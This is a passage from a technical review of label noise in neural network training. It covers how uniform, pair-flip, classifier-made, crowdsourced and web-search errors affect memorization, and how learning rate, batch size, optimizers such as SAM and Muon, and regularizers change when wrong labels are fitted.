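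The ideal losses explain much of this. At 40% noise, the ideal loss is higher on mislabeled examples than on clean ones by 2.6 under uniform noise, but by only 0.4 under pair-flip noise. Ordinary differences between images can easily hide the smaller gap.

Results on text are less clear. In *AlleNoise* (2024), a benchmark for text classification, memorization at 40% noise was very low for both uniform and pair-flip noise, and somewhat higher for two other kinds of class-dependent noise. So sending all of a class's errors to one other class does not always make them easier to memorize.

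### Past the thresholds

At 60% pair-flip noise, 600 of the 1,000 cats are labeled "dog" and 400 are labeled "cat". A network that follows the most common label will start by classifying every cat as a dog. It fits the mislabeled cats first and has to memorize the clean ones, which reverses the clean-first order. At 100%, the classes have swapped labels, so a network can fit the training set perfectly and get every test image wrong.

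Uniform noise has no such dominant wrong label. At 95% noise, 5% of the examples in a class have the true label and about 10.6% have each wrong label, which leaves little to learn except that the true label is rarer than the others. The information the labels give about the true class falls to zero at 90% noise, then rises slightly towards 100%.

Under pair-flip noise, choosing the most common label fails at the 50% threshold, even though the labels still contain 2.3 of the possible 3.3 bits of information. A "dog" label, for example, still narrows an image down to a dog or a cat.

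### When the most common label is right but accuracy still falls

Below the thresholds, the most common label for every unambiguous image is its true class. Test accuracy still falls late in training. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Searching to Exploit Memorization Effect in Learning with Noisy Labels* that it rose and then slowly dropped under both uniform and pair-flip noise.

Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, tested whether knowing the exact noise probabilities would prevent the drop in test accuracy. They applied forward correction, which uses the noise probabilities to convert the network's predicted class probabilities into probabilities of the observed labels, then calculates the loss from those. Even with these exact probabilities, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked early and then fell to the level reached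 without correction.

The reason is visible in the loss of a single image. For a cat labeled "dog" at 45% pair-flip noise, the corrected loss is

$$-\ln(0.55\,p_{\text{dog}} + 0.45\,p_{\text{cat}}).$$

The loss is 0.80 if the network is certain of "cat" and 0.60 if it is certain of "dog". Under uniform noise, the losses are 3.0 and 0.60. In both cases, the network lowers its loss by fitting the wrong label once it can treat that image separately from other cats.

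Feng and colleagues assume that the network ends up memorizing one randomly drawn label for every possible input. Its final accuracy is then roughly the share of correct labels, which is 55% for both kinds of noise at a 45% noise rate. This matches the final accuracies in the MNIST runs with uniform noise. The estimate also suggests that the kind of noise mostly affects the height of the accuracy peak and the time before memorization, and that a network with a higher peak loses more accuracy afterward.

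## Label noise that depends on the input: synthetic, human and web errors

Uniform and pair-flip noise don't depend on what an image looks like, but people and search engines mislabel some images more often than others. Researchers have studied such input-dependent errors using labels made from a classifier's mistakes, labels from paid workers and images from web searches, and the results differ among the three.

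### Making wrong labels from a classifier's confusions

In 2021, Chen, Ye and colleagues, in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, published a recipe that can add input-dependent noise to any correctly labeled dataset, at any noise rate:

1. Train a network on the correct labels for $T$ epochs. After each epoch, record the probabilities it gives for every training image.
2. Average each image's probabilities over all epochs.
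3. Find the wrong class with the highest average. This class is the image's candidate label, and its average probability is the image's mislabeling score.
4. Rank all images by score. Give the top share $p$ their candidate labels and leave the rest alone.

If $f^t_k(x)$ is the probability of class $k$ after epoch $t$ and $y$ is the true class, the score is

$$N(x) = \max_{k \neq y} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f^t_k(x).$$

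Suppose the network gives "dog" probabilities of 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20 over three epochs for a dark photograph of a cat. The image's score for "dog" is 0.45. The table shows this image and three others, all invented, at a noise rate of 50%.

| Image | True class | Candidate label | Score | Given label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark photograph of a cat | cat | dog | 0.45 | dog |
| Bird against the sky | bird | airplane | 0.30 | airplane |
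| Truck from the side | truck | automobile | 0.08 | truck |
| Cat in good light | cat | dog | 0.03 | cat |

The scores fully determine which images get wrong labels. Because the ranking covers the whole dataset, classes that are easy to confuse get more errors. At higher noise rates, images further down the ranking get wrong labels too. On an easy dataset such as MNIST, the top 40% must include many digits that nobody would misread, so high noise rates there imitate human error poorly.

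### Why a network can learn the errors as a pattern

Many of these wrong labels match what a network predicts early in training. A second network will probably also mistake the dark cat for a dog at first, and that mistake now matches the given label. Similar dark cats have the same wrong label, so the network can learn one rule for all of them.

Chen and colleagues checked whether real errors can be learned in this way on Clothing1M, a set of one million clothing photographs from shopping websites in 14 classes, with labels taken from the surrounding text. If the noise were class-dependent, no network could predict the given labels of new images better than by naming the most common label of each true class. Its error would be at least

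$$1 - \sum_p w_p \max_q T_{pq},$$

where $w_p$ is the share of images in class $p$ and $T_{pq}$ is the probability that an image of class $p$ gets label $q$. From a subset with corrected labels, they estimated this minimum at 38.2%. They then trained ResNet-50 on half of the data, and its error on the given labels of the other half was 16.05%. With 500,000 held-out images, sampling error cannot explain a gap of 22 points.

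The result also implies that the network predicted at least 58% of the wrong labels on images it had never trained on, because it matched 84% of the given labels and at most 61.8% of those were correct. Sellers may reuse photographs along with their descriptions, in which case a random split would put copies in both halves and the network could have recalled some labels. I expect this to explain at most part of the gap, but the experiment does not rule it out.

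Under input-dependent noise, $\kappa$, the chance-corrected measure of memorization, can be well above zero for a network that has memorized nothing, because the network and the labelers can mistake the same cats for dogs. A better baseline than chance is the share of wrong labels that the network predicts on held-out images.

### Early fitting without a later drop

Suppose workers mislabel 300 of 1,000 truck photographs as "automobile". In one case the errors fall on trucks at random. In the other, 250 of them fall on the 350 trucks that look like cars and 50 on the remaining 650. Suppose also that the network first learns the most common label for each kind of truck and later memorizes every label. Once it has memorized them, it gives a new truck the label of a randomly chosen training truck of the same kind.

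| Stage | Errors | $A$ | $M$ | $R$ | Accuracy on new trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Random | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Early | Mostly on car-like trucks | 86% | 83% | 17% | 65% |
| Late | Random | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Late | Mostly on car-like trucks | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |

With random errors, all three claims hold: the network fits clean examples first, goes through a true-class phase, and reaches its peak accuracy early. When the errors are concentrated on car-like trucks, the network fits most of the wrong labels at the same time as the clean ones, and its accuracy on new trucks later rises slightly. The noise rate and final accuracy are the same in both cases. Errors that the network fits early lower its accuracy from the start, so memorizing the rest does little further harm.

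The 50% vote-count threshold for pair-flip noise therefore applies to each group of similar images separately. Oyen and colleagues tested this idea with their artificial points in a plane, using five rules for choosing which points to mislabel. The most harmful rule mislabeled the points farthest from the true class boundaries and substantially reduced accuracy at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. Such errors can outnumber the correct labels in a region where the true class is clear, which creates a new boundary there. The choice of which points to mislabel matters more than the choice of wrong label. When every point was equally likely to be mislabeled and only the wrong label depended on position, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that under class-dependent noise.

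The effect was smaller on images. Oyen and colleagues relabeled CIFAR-10 according to visual similarity and trained networks with four methods designed to resist label noise. At a noise rate of 40%, test accuracy averaged 77.3% under input-dependent noise and 78.3% under class-dependent noise, by my calculation over their 12 combinations of method and number of wrong classes. The difference also shrank in their five-dimensional data as the number of classes grew.

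### Training on classifier-made errors

Chen and colleagues compared their noise with uniform noise at rates of 20% and 40%. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 50 epochs and a Wide ResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer) on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs.

At equal noise rates, training accuracy was higher under input-dependent noise, which has been interpreted as a sign that such errors are easier to fit. But this noise is made by giving wrong labels to the hardest images, so the correctly labeled images that remain are easier, and that could explain part of the higher training accuracy. Peak test accuracy is better evidence. It was much lower under input-dependent noise, as expected if the network learns some errors together with the correct pattern.

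Test accuracy still peaked before the network had fitted all the labels, then fell less than it did under uniform noise. On MNIST, the fall began very early in training, and final accuracy was 85.6% at 20% noise and 65.8% at 40%. Baygorrea and Gomes's runs with uniform noise ended at almost the same accuracies, 85.5% and 65.9%. The networks and optimizers differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it is what we would expect from the truck example.

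The evidence for a true-class phase comes from individual images. For several mislabeled images at 20% noise, Chen and colleagues plotted the probabilities that the network gave to the true class and to the wrong training label. The true-class probability often rose to a high value and oscillated before the network settled on the wrong label. The size of the swings and the epoch at which they ended differed greatly between images. The plots show that a network can find an image's true class under this noise, but not how common this is among mislabeled images.

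A correction method called SEAL provides indirect evidence about the rest. It averages each image's predicted probabilities over all epochs, trains a new network on these averages instead of the given labels, and repeats the process. For the mislabeled images, Chen and colleagues measured the distance between the averaged probabilities and the true label, which equals one minus the average probability of the true class. This distance starts at 1 for every mislabeled image, and it shrank over successive rounds at all noise rates from 10 to 40%. At 40%, three rounds raised final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.7% to 83.0%, and ten rounds raised it on MNIST from 65.8% to 80.7%. Averaging could hardly have helped this much if the network had never given the true classes a substantial probability. On Clothing1M, however, accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 70.6%.

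Knowing which examples are clean is also less useful under this noise. If every dog-like cat is labeled "dog", a perfect selection of the clean examples contains no dog-like cats. Chen and colleagues point out that a network trained on such a selection learns from a different range of images than it will be tested on.

### Labels from paid workers

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected human errors on images whose true classes were already known. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Workers had two minutes to label ten images for three cents, and those who labeled more than the average got a bonus. The researchers rejected workers who answered in a fixed pattern but did not use the true classes to screen anyone, so careless answers remained.

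The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10N, has several sets of given labels. Each of the three "random" sets contains one worker's answer per image and has about 18% wrong labels. The "aggregate" set takes the majority answer and has 9% wrong labels. The "worst" set takes a wrong answer whenever at least one of the three workers gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. No labeling project would produce the "worst" set, because choosing the wrong answers requires knowing the true classes.

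Its errors are also less systematic than they may seem. The error rates of the three random sets add up to 53.0% of the images, but only 40.2% of the images have any error, so at least 27.4% of the images have exactly one wrong label out of three. For more than two thirds of the mislabeled images in the "worst" set, the other two workers therefore gave the correct label. Many of these errors are probably slips on recognizable images, and the rest are on images that confuse people in general.

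For CIFAR-100N, each CIFAR-100 image was labeled by one worker, who chose first among 20 broad groups and then among the classes in that group. Of these labels, 40.2% counted as wrong, though some of those are defensible. For a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, the official label is "flatfish" and the worker's is "man". For a few classes, including streetcars and shrews, the most common label was wrong.

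To isolate the effect of the image, Wei and colleagues made a synthetic counterpart for each set of human labels. They counted how often workers gave each label to images of each true class, then drew new labels at random with the same frequencies. Both versions have the same noise rate and confuse the same classes equally often. The only difference is that, within a class, the synthetic errors don't depend on the image.

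They also tested whether the human errors depend on the image within a class. They divided each class into five clusters of similar images and compared the label frequencies in each cluster with those under synthetic noise. The frequencies differed significantly in every CIFAR-10 class except automobiles, but in only about half of the CIFAR-100 classes. Each test used ten repetitions with different image augmentation but the same human labels, so the reported significance levels are probably too optimistic.

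### Human errors are easier to memorize

Wei and colleagues count an image as memorized if the network gives any class a probability above 0.95. Unlike the memorized fraction $M$, this measure leaves out an image whose wrong label gets a probability of 0.6, and includes a mislabeled cat that the network classifies as a cat with a probability of 0.97. Their plots therefore show confident right and confident wrong predictions separately, for both clean and mislabeled images.

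With this measure, ResNet-34 memorized wrong human labels more easily than synthetic ones. The truck example suggests that a wrong label is easier to memorize when the network already gives it a high probability based on the image. Among car-like trucks, 71% of the labels are "automobile", so a network that has learned this pattern gives "automobile" a probability of 0.71. To reach 0.95, the gap between the scores for "automobile" and "truck" has to grow by about 2.0. If the errors are random, the network starts from 0.30 and the gap has to grow by 3.8.

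Human errors also lowered test accuracy more. The table shows accuracy after ordinary training with the cross-entropy loss, averaged over five runs. Without added errors, the network reached 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and 76.7% on CIFAR-100.

| Label set | Wrong labels | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, matched synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, aggregate | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, first random set | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
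| CIFAR-10N, worst | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

The effect is clearest in the aggregate set. With 9% synthetic errors, the network lost less than one point compared with clean labels, but with 9% human errors it lost five. Majority voting removes most isolated mistakes but keeps the errors that several workers share, which are the ones a network can learn as a pattern.

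On CIFAR-100N, the difference is 1.2 points, about as large as the variation between runs. One likely reason it is so small is that the errors in about half of the classes depend little on the image. Another is that the same classes have a wrong most common label in the synthetic version, and those classes are hard to learn under either kind of noise.

### Errors from image search

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, built training sets with a controlled amount of web noise. They searched for images of the 100 classes in Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, and the 196 car models in Stanford Cars. Three to five workers then judged whether each search result matched its class. For a noise rate of 40%, the researchers replaced 40% of the original images with rejected search results and kept the class labels. They compared these sets with sets whose noisy labels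 were drawn uniformly from the wrong classes.

The table shows validation accuracy, scored against correct labels, for networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet without any method for handling label noise. Each "drop" is peak accuracy minus final accuracy, in percentage points.

| Noise rate | Uniform: peak | Final | Drop | Web: peak | Final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 72.8% | 0.3 | 70.9% | 68.5% | 2.4 |
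| 10% | 69.0% | 63.9% | 5.1 | 70.8% | 63.9% | 6.9 |
| 20% | 63.0% | 58.0% | 5.0 | 68.3% | 60.3% | 8.0 |
| 40% | 56.9% | 43.5% | 13.4 | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| 60% | 44.6% | 26.0% | 18.6 | 57.6% | 49.0% | 8.6 |
| 80% | 25.9% | 14.0% | 11.9 | 48.8% | 39.8% | 9.0 |

Web errors did far less harm than uniform errors at high noise rates. At 80% noise, final accuracy was 39.8% under web noise and 14.0% under uniform noise. However, web noise did not always give higher peak accuracy. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, peak accuracy on Mini-ImageNet at 40% noise was slightly lower under web noise than under uniform noise (80.7% compared with 81.6%), although final accuracy was much higher (74.0% compared with 61.0%).

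Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks "may not learn patterns first" on web noise. They argue that a large drop from peak accuracy means the network found a good pattern before memorizing, and that the drop is considerably smaller under web noise and close to zero on Stanford Cars. Their results support this only in part. On Mini-ImageNet, trained from scratch, the drop was larger under web noise than under uniform noise at 10 and 20%, and the drop under web noise was still 9 to 10 points at higher rates. On Stanford Cars, the drop was under one point at 40% web noise. But it was also small, 3.2 points, under 40% uniform noise when the network trained from scratch, so a small drop on Stanford Cars is not specific to web errors.

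Another problem with the inference is that networks can fit correct labels before wrong ones even if accuracy never falls, so a missing early peak does not rule out that order. Jiang and colleagues did not report separate curves for clean and mislabeled images, so their results do not show which the networks fit first.

Many web errors are probably harmless because the image shows something outside the list of classes, such as a fly in the search results for "ladybug". A network may easily learn to call flies ladybugs, because they look alike, but this does not lower its accuracy on a test set without flies. Under uniform noise, by contrast, every mislabeled image belongs to a class in the test set. Jiang and colleagues themselves suggest that web errors are less harmful because the images are visually or semantically related to the correct ones.

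Oyen and colleagues object that swapping images also changes the kind of photograph in the training set, so the effect of the labels is hard to isolate. Jiang and colleagues had partly addressed this with training sets made only of web images, some labeled correctly and some not. Final accuracy varied even less across noise rates in these sets than in the main ones, so the mixture of sources does not explain the milder effect of web noise.

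Web label errors are not always mild. In Clothing1M, many wrong labels name another class in the dataset, so mislabeling a garment affects predictions on test images of the same kind. ResNet-50 matched the sellers' labels on 84% of held-out images, but in a separate run classified only 69% of test images correctly.

### Which claims hold for each source of error

| Source of errors | Clean-first order | True-class phase | Early peak |
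|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confusions | Likely, but weaker than under uniform noise | Present for some images, share unknown | Present, with a lower peak and a smaller drop |
| Paid workers | Weaker than under matched synthetic noise | Plausible for isolated slips, unlikely for shared errors | No direct evidence |
| Image search | No direct evidence | Undefined for images outside the class list | Present on Mini-ImageNet, almost absent on Stanford Cars |

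The early peak under classifier-made noise implies that the network learned something general before it had fitted every label, which makes the clean-first order likely. The best argument for a true-class phase under human errors is that most mislabeled images in the "worst" set have two correct labels from other workers, so their true class is usually recognizable. But a network that learns the most common label for each kind of image will learn the shared errors along with the correct labels. CIFAR-10N and the controlled web images both record which labels are wrong, so tracking $A$ and $M$ on them would settle the order directly.

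## Learning rate, batch size and optimizer

The learning rate, the batch size and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) can each affect when a network fits wrong labels. They can do this by speeding up or slowing down training as a whole, or by changing what the network fits first.

### Speed and order

A setting affects the order of learning if it changes how many wrong labels the network has memorized by the time it fits the clean examples. If it only makes all of training faster or slower, that number stays the same. The table compares an invented baseline with three other invented settings.

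| Setting | $A$ reaches 90% | $M$ reaches 10% | $M$ at epoch 10 | $M$ when $A$ reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | epoch 5 | epoch 10 | 10% | 2% |
| Half speed | epoch 10 | epoch 20 | 2% | 2% |
| Slower on wrong labels only | epoch 5 | epoch 20 | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong labels first | epoch 10 | epoch 5 | 30% | 30% |

At epoch 10, the half-speed network seems to resist wrong labels much better than the baseline. However, it is only five epochs behind, and by the time it fits 90% of the clean examples it has memorized just as many wrong labels. If a setting changes only speed by a factor $c$, then

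$$A_2(t) = A_1(ct), \qquad M_2(t) = M_1(ct),$$

and a plot of $M$ against $A$ looks the same for both runs. The setting affects order only if that plot changes. It can do so by widening the gap between the two groups, as in the third row, or by reversing them, as in the fourth.

### The early peak with different optimizers

Yao and colleagues tested whether the early peak depends on the training settings. They trained ResNets, DenseNets (convolutional networks with extra connections between layers) and small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 20% or 50% uniform label noise or 45% pair-flip noise. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the optimizer, which was SGD, Adam or RMSProp. Like Adam, RMSProp adapts the step size for each weight.

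Yao and colleagues report that the rise and slow drop in test accuracy did not depend on the network, the optimizer or its settings. This is good evidence that the early peak is not specific to one training setup. It is weaker evidence that networks fit correct labels first, because the curves show overall training accuracy and not $A$ and $M$ separately. Curves of the same shape can also peak at different epochs and heights. Yao and colleagues use the pattern to decide how many high-loss examples to discard during training, and they search for a new schedule on each dataset because they doubt that one schedule suits all of them.

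### Large and small initial learning rates

*Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) gives the clearest case of a learning rate changing the order of learning. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, starting at a rate of 0.1 or 0.01. For the first 60 epochs, the network with the smaller rate had higher training and validation accuracy. The schedule then cut both rates to a fifth, and the network with the larger initial rate overtook the other, reaching a final validation accuracy of 90.4% against 84.9%.

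To explain this, they constructed a two-class dataset whose inputs contain one or both of two patterns. A straight boundary separates the classes in the first pattern, but the pattern is noisy, so a network needs many examples to find the boundary. The second pattern is one of three nearly identical directions. The middle direction belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, so no straight boundary separates the classes, but a network has only three directions to memorize. In the simplified version, 20% of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% only the three-direction pattern, and 60% both.

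With a small learning rate, a network with one hidden layer quickly memorizes the three directions. It then correctly classifies the 60% of examples that have both patterns, so their loss is close to zero and they hardly affect the weights. The network has to learn the noisy pattern from the 20% of examples that have only that pattern. With a large rate, random variation in the updates keeps switching units on and off, which prevents the precise arrangement that the three directions require. The network therefore learns the noisy pattern first, from 80% of the examples, and memorizes the directions after the rate drops.

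In the formal version, there are $N$ training examples and each pattern has $d$ dimensions. Only about $d/2$ examples contain the noisy pattern alone, which is too few to find its boundary. The network with the small learning rate misclassifies a constant share of new examples that contain only this pattern. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error of the network with the large rate is $\sqrt{d/N}$ times that of the network with the small rate.

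Li and colleagues also produced the reversal with photographs. They left 10,000 CIFAR-10 images unchanged and added a 7×7-pixel patch, whose small variations indicated the class, to the other 40,000. In a fifth of the cases, the network saw the patch without the photograph. One network trained at a learning rate of 0.004 throughout, while the other started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30. The table shows accuracy on validation images without a patch.

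| Training images | Small rate | Large rate, then cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unchanged | 65% | 76% |
| 10,000 unchanged and 40,000 with a patch | 69.9% | 87.6% |
| 50,000 unchanged | 83% | 90% |

The network with the small learning rate learned the patch almost immediately and gained only about 5 of a possible 18 points from the 40,000 other images. The network with the large rate gained about 12 of a possible 14 points from them, and it learned the patch only after the rate was cut. The two networks therefore learned the photographs and the patch in opposite orders.

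Noise seems to matter more than step size. When Li and colleagues added noise inside the network trained with a small learning rate, then reduced the noise after epoch 30, accuracy on images without a patch rose from 69.9% to 81.4%.

However, all the labels in these experiments were correct. Thousands of images share the patch, whereas a wrong label under uniform noise belongs to a single image. The experiments make it plausible that a small learning rate makes networks memorize wrong labels earlier, but they don't measure this effect.

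### Cutting the learning rate

Many training schedules lower the learning rate partway through. To see why this could affect $M$, consider one weight. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, so the weight fluctuates around the value that training pulls it towards. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the pull and $\tau^2$ the variance of the gradient noise. The fluctuation settles at the variance $v$ that an update leaves unchanged:

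$$v = (1-\eta\lambda)^2\, v + \eta^2\tau^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \approx \frac{\eta\tau^2}{2\lambda}$$

when $\eta\lambda$ is small. Li and colleagues use the same balance in their theory, with weight decay as the pull. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides $\tau^2$ by $B$, so $v$ is proportional to $\eta/B$. Cutting the rate to a tenth should therefore reduce the fluctuation about as much as making the batches ten times larger.

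Suppose that, for a cat mislabeled "dog", the score for "dog" exceeds the score for "cat" by 0.5 on average, and this difference fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. The network then predicts "dog" 69% of the time. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, the standard deviation is about 0.32 and the network predicts "dog" 94% of the time, even if it has learned nothing new about this cat. If "cat" is ahead by 0.5 instead, the same cut lowers the share of "dog" predictions from 31% to 6%. A cut should therefore raise $M$ quickly if memorization is already under way, and may lower it at first if the network still favors the true class.

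Lin and Bradic's cats-and-dogs runs match the first case, because $M$ was already rising before the cut and much of its rise came afterwards. But they did not report a run without the cut, so some of the later rise might have happened anyway.

In Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST experiments with Adam, most runs with wrong labels reached interpolation when the learning rate fell gradually, and none did at a constant rate, but test accuracy fell by about the same amount with both schedules. $M$ reached 96 to 98% on average even at a constant rate, so lowering the rate mainly helped the network fit the last few wrong labels.

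Very large batches also reduce the noise. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* reports that networks trained on the full batch fit wrong labels first, even on MNIST. But removing batch noise doesn't always reverse the order, since linear models trained on the full batch can still fit clean examples first.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) modifies gradient descent to seek weights at which small changes barely raise the loss. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced the method, reports that on CIFAR-10 SAM beat all but one of the earlier methods designed for label noise, although SAM itself was designed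 for a different purpose.

In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) studied a version of SAM that makes the move separately for each example. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong, at a constant learning rate and without data augmentation. The best test accuracy was 69.5% with SAM and 52.5% with SGD. With SAM, the network also reached a higher $A$ before $M$ rose above chance. SAM therefore did more than slow training down, since a slower run that fit the examples in the same order would eventually reach the same peak.

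Baek and colleagues first explain the effect for a linear classifier with two classes. Let $z$ be the score in favor of an example's given label. The size of the example's gradient is proportional to $\sigma(-z)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. SAM multiplies it by

$$\frac{\sigma(-z + C)}{\sigma(-z)},$$

where $C$ is $\rho$ times the length of the input vector. This factor is larger for examples that the classifier already fits.

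Suppose there are 70 clean examples with $z = 1$ and 30 mislabeled ones with $z = -1$, and $C = 1$. With ordinary gradient descent, the clean examples contribute $70 \times 0.27 \approx 19$ and the mislabeled ones $30 \times 0.73 \approx 22$, so the mislabeled examples already outweigh the clean ones. With SAM, the contributions are $70 \times 0.50 = 35$ and $30 \times 0.88 \approx 26$, so the clean examples still outweigh the mislabeled ones.

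In an experiment with 500 points in 1,000 dimensions and 40% of the labels flipped, increasing $\rho$ slowed the fall in the ratio of clean to mislabeled gradients and raised the best test accuracy.

In deep networks, SAM also increased the relative gradient weight of clean examples, but this was not the main reason for its success. An example's gradient is the product of two parts: the difference between the prediction and the label, and the effect of the weights on the scores. Baek and colleagues applied SAM to each part separately.

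| Training method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5% |
| SAM on the difference between prediction and label only | 54.1% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs | 60.8% |
| SAM on the effect of the weights only | 69.2% |
| Full SAM | 69.5% |

The first part gives clean examples their extra weight, but applying SAM to it alone gained less than two points. Applying SAM only to the second part kept almost all of the benefit. Baek and colleagues show that, in a two-layer linear network, applying SAM to the second part acts approximately like a penalty on the last layer's weights and inputs, which keeps the scores small. In ResNet-18, the penalty alone recovered about half of the gain.

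Small scores could help because they keep clean examples contributing to the gradient. With ten classes, if the score for the given label can exceed the other scores by at most 2, the loss can't fall below $\ln(1 + 9e^{-2}) \approx 0.80$. If the limit is 8, the loss can fall to 0.003. At a loss of 0.80 the network gives the label a probability of 0.45, so a correctly classified clean example still has a substantial gradient. This explanation resembles the one for linear models, although the mechanism is less direct.

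SAM also improved test accuracy by 8 points when there were no wrong labels, so perhaps half of the 17-point gain is unrelated to label noise. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) offers another explanation for the rest. For weights where the gradients of mislabeled examples dominate, SAM amplifies the clean gradients more than the mislabeled ones, which reduces the influence of the wrong labels. A variant that strengthens this effect memorized fewer wrong labels than SAM did. Baek and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because giving clean examples more influence overall is different from changing the balance at individual weights.

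### Muon, AdamW and SGD on shuffled text

Muon is a recent optimizer that spreads each update to a weight matrix over many directions. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared it with SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately. They divided 40 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text into blocks of 1,024 and shuffled the tokens in half of the blocks, so that a network could reproduce those blocks only by memorizing them. They then trained a language model the size of GPT-2-small on the mixture.

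The table shows how often the model reproduced the next token, or the next eight, exactly after seeing 128 tokens of a training text.

| Optimizer | Clean, next token | Clean, next eight | Shuffled, next token | Shuffled, next eight | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.4% | 60.3% | 32.9% | 1.3% | 2.310 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 49.8% | 55.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| Muon | 88.9% | 44.8% | 65.0% | 12.2% | 1.143 |

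The model learned the clean text first with all three optimizers. Accuracy on shuffled text began to rise much earlier with Muon. Liu, Wang and Zhang think this is because Muon's updates can store more unrelated information.

Training speed alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If SGD were just slower than Muon, the SGD model would be behind on both kinds of text, but it was ahead on clean text and far behind on shuffled text. Speed could still explain this if the Muon model's accuracy on clean text had peaked during training and then fallen.

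The test is an imperfect stand-in for label noise, because a model that predicts the next token of a clean training text 90% of the time has probably memorized much of that text too. The clean scores therefore do not measure pattern learning alone. The ranking of the optimizers may also depend on the task. The model memorized shuffled text least with SGD, but in the MNIST runs SGD was the optimizer that brought every network to interpolation.

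### Equal epochs and equal training loss

These studies match their runs in different ways, which affects what can be concluded from them.

| Comparison | Runs matched by |
|---|---|
| Optimizers, learning rates and batch sizes on three image datasets | Epochs |
| Large and small learning rates, theorem | Training loss, at least as low for the small rate |
| Large and small learning rates, photographs | Epochs |
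| SGD and Adam, constant and falling rates, on MNIST | Epochs |
| SAM and SGD | Each run's best test accuracy |
| Muon, AdamW and SGD on text | End of training, at very different losses |

Only the theorem compares runs at a similar training loss, and this can matter a lot. In the Wide ResNet example, the small learning rate looks better at epoch 50, but the network with the large rate has fitted less of its training data by then. The theorem compares the two rates after both networks have reached a low loss, where the large rate gives the lower test error.

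Comparing runs after equal epochs is especially misleading for wrong labels. At 40% uniform noise, a network that has found every true class but memorized no labels has a training loss of at least $0.6 \times 0.51 + 0.4 \times 3.11 \approx 1.55$. Suppose that after 50 epochs one run has a loss of 1.6 and another a loss of 0.8. The second has certainly memorized some wrong labels, while the first may have memorized none. The first setting may resist wrong labels or may only train more slowly, and comparing $M$ at epoch 50 can't distinguish the two. Runs with different batch sizes also make different numbers of updates in the same number of epochs, since doubling the batch size halves the updates per epoch.

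Comparing runs at the same training loss avoids this problem but can create another. Baek and colleagues found that SAM keeps the loss on clean examples much higher than SGD does for the same difference between $A$ and $M$. A network trained with SAM would therefore have to memorize more wrong labels to reach the same total loss as SGD, which would make SAM look worse than it is. It is safer to compare $M$ when each run reaches the same $A$. This requires separate curves for clean and mislabeled examples, which Yao and colleagues don't include in their learning-rate and batch-size comparisons.

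## Regularization, data augmentation and architecture

A training recipe can also limit what a network is able to fit. Such a limit delays the fitting of wrong labels if the memorized fraction $M$ rises later, and prevents it if $M$ stays low however long training lasts. As with the learning rate, the limit changes the order of fitting if it alters $M$ at a given accuracy on clean examples.

### Regularizers on real and random labels

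Regularization is any measure that discourages a network from fitting its training set too closely. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every update. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every update, so the network can't depend on a few particular units for any one example. Noise injection adds random numbers to the pixels or to the outputs of the hidden units. Adversarial training adds training images that a search algorithm has altered slightly to change the network's prediction.

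Arpit and colleagues trained two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for each regularizer at each strength, one with the real labels and one with fully random labels. The dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9 and the weight decay from 0 to 1. They combined adversarial training with dropout. For each regularizer, they plotted the final training accuracy on random labels against the best validation accuracy on real labels. The table uses invented numbers to show how to read such a curve.

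| Strength | Flat curve: random labels fitted | Validation accuracy, real labels | Steep curve: random labels fitted | Validation accuracy, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 78% | 100% | 78% |
| Medium | 60% | 78% | 60% | 70% |
| High | 20% | 77% | 20% | 50% |

Two regularizers can hinder memorization equally, yet one barely reduces accuracy on new photographs while the other also keeps the network from learning the patterns in real ones. In the experiment, dropout came closest to hindering memorization without reducing accuracy on new photographs, especially when combined with adversarial training.

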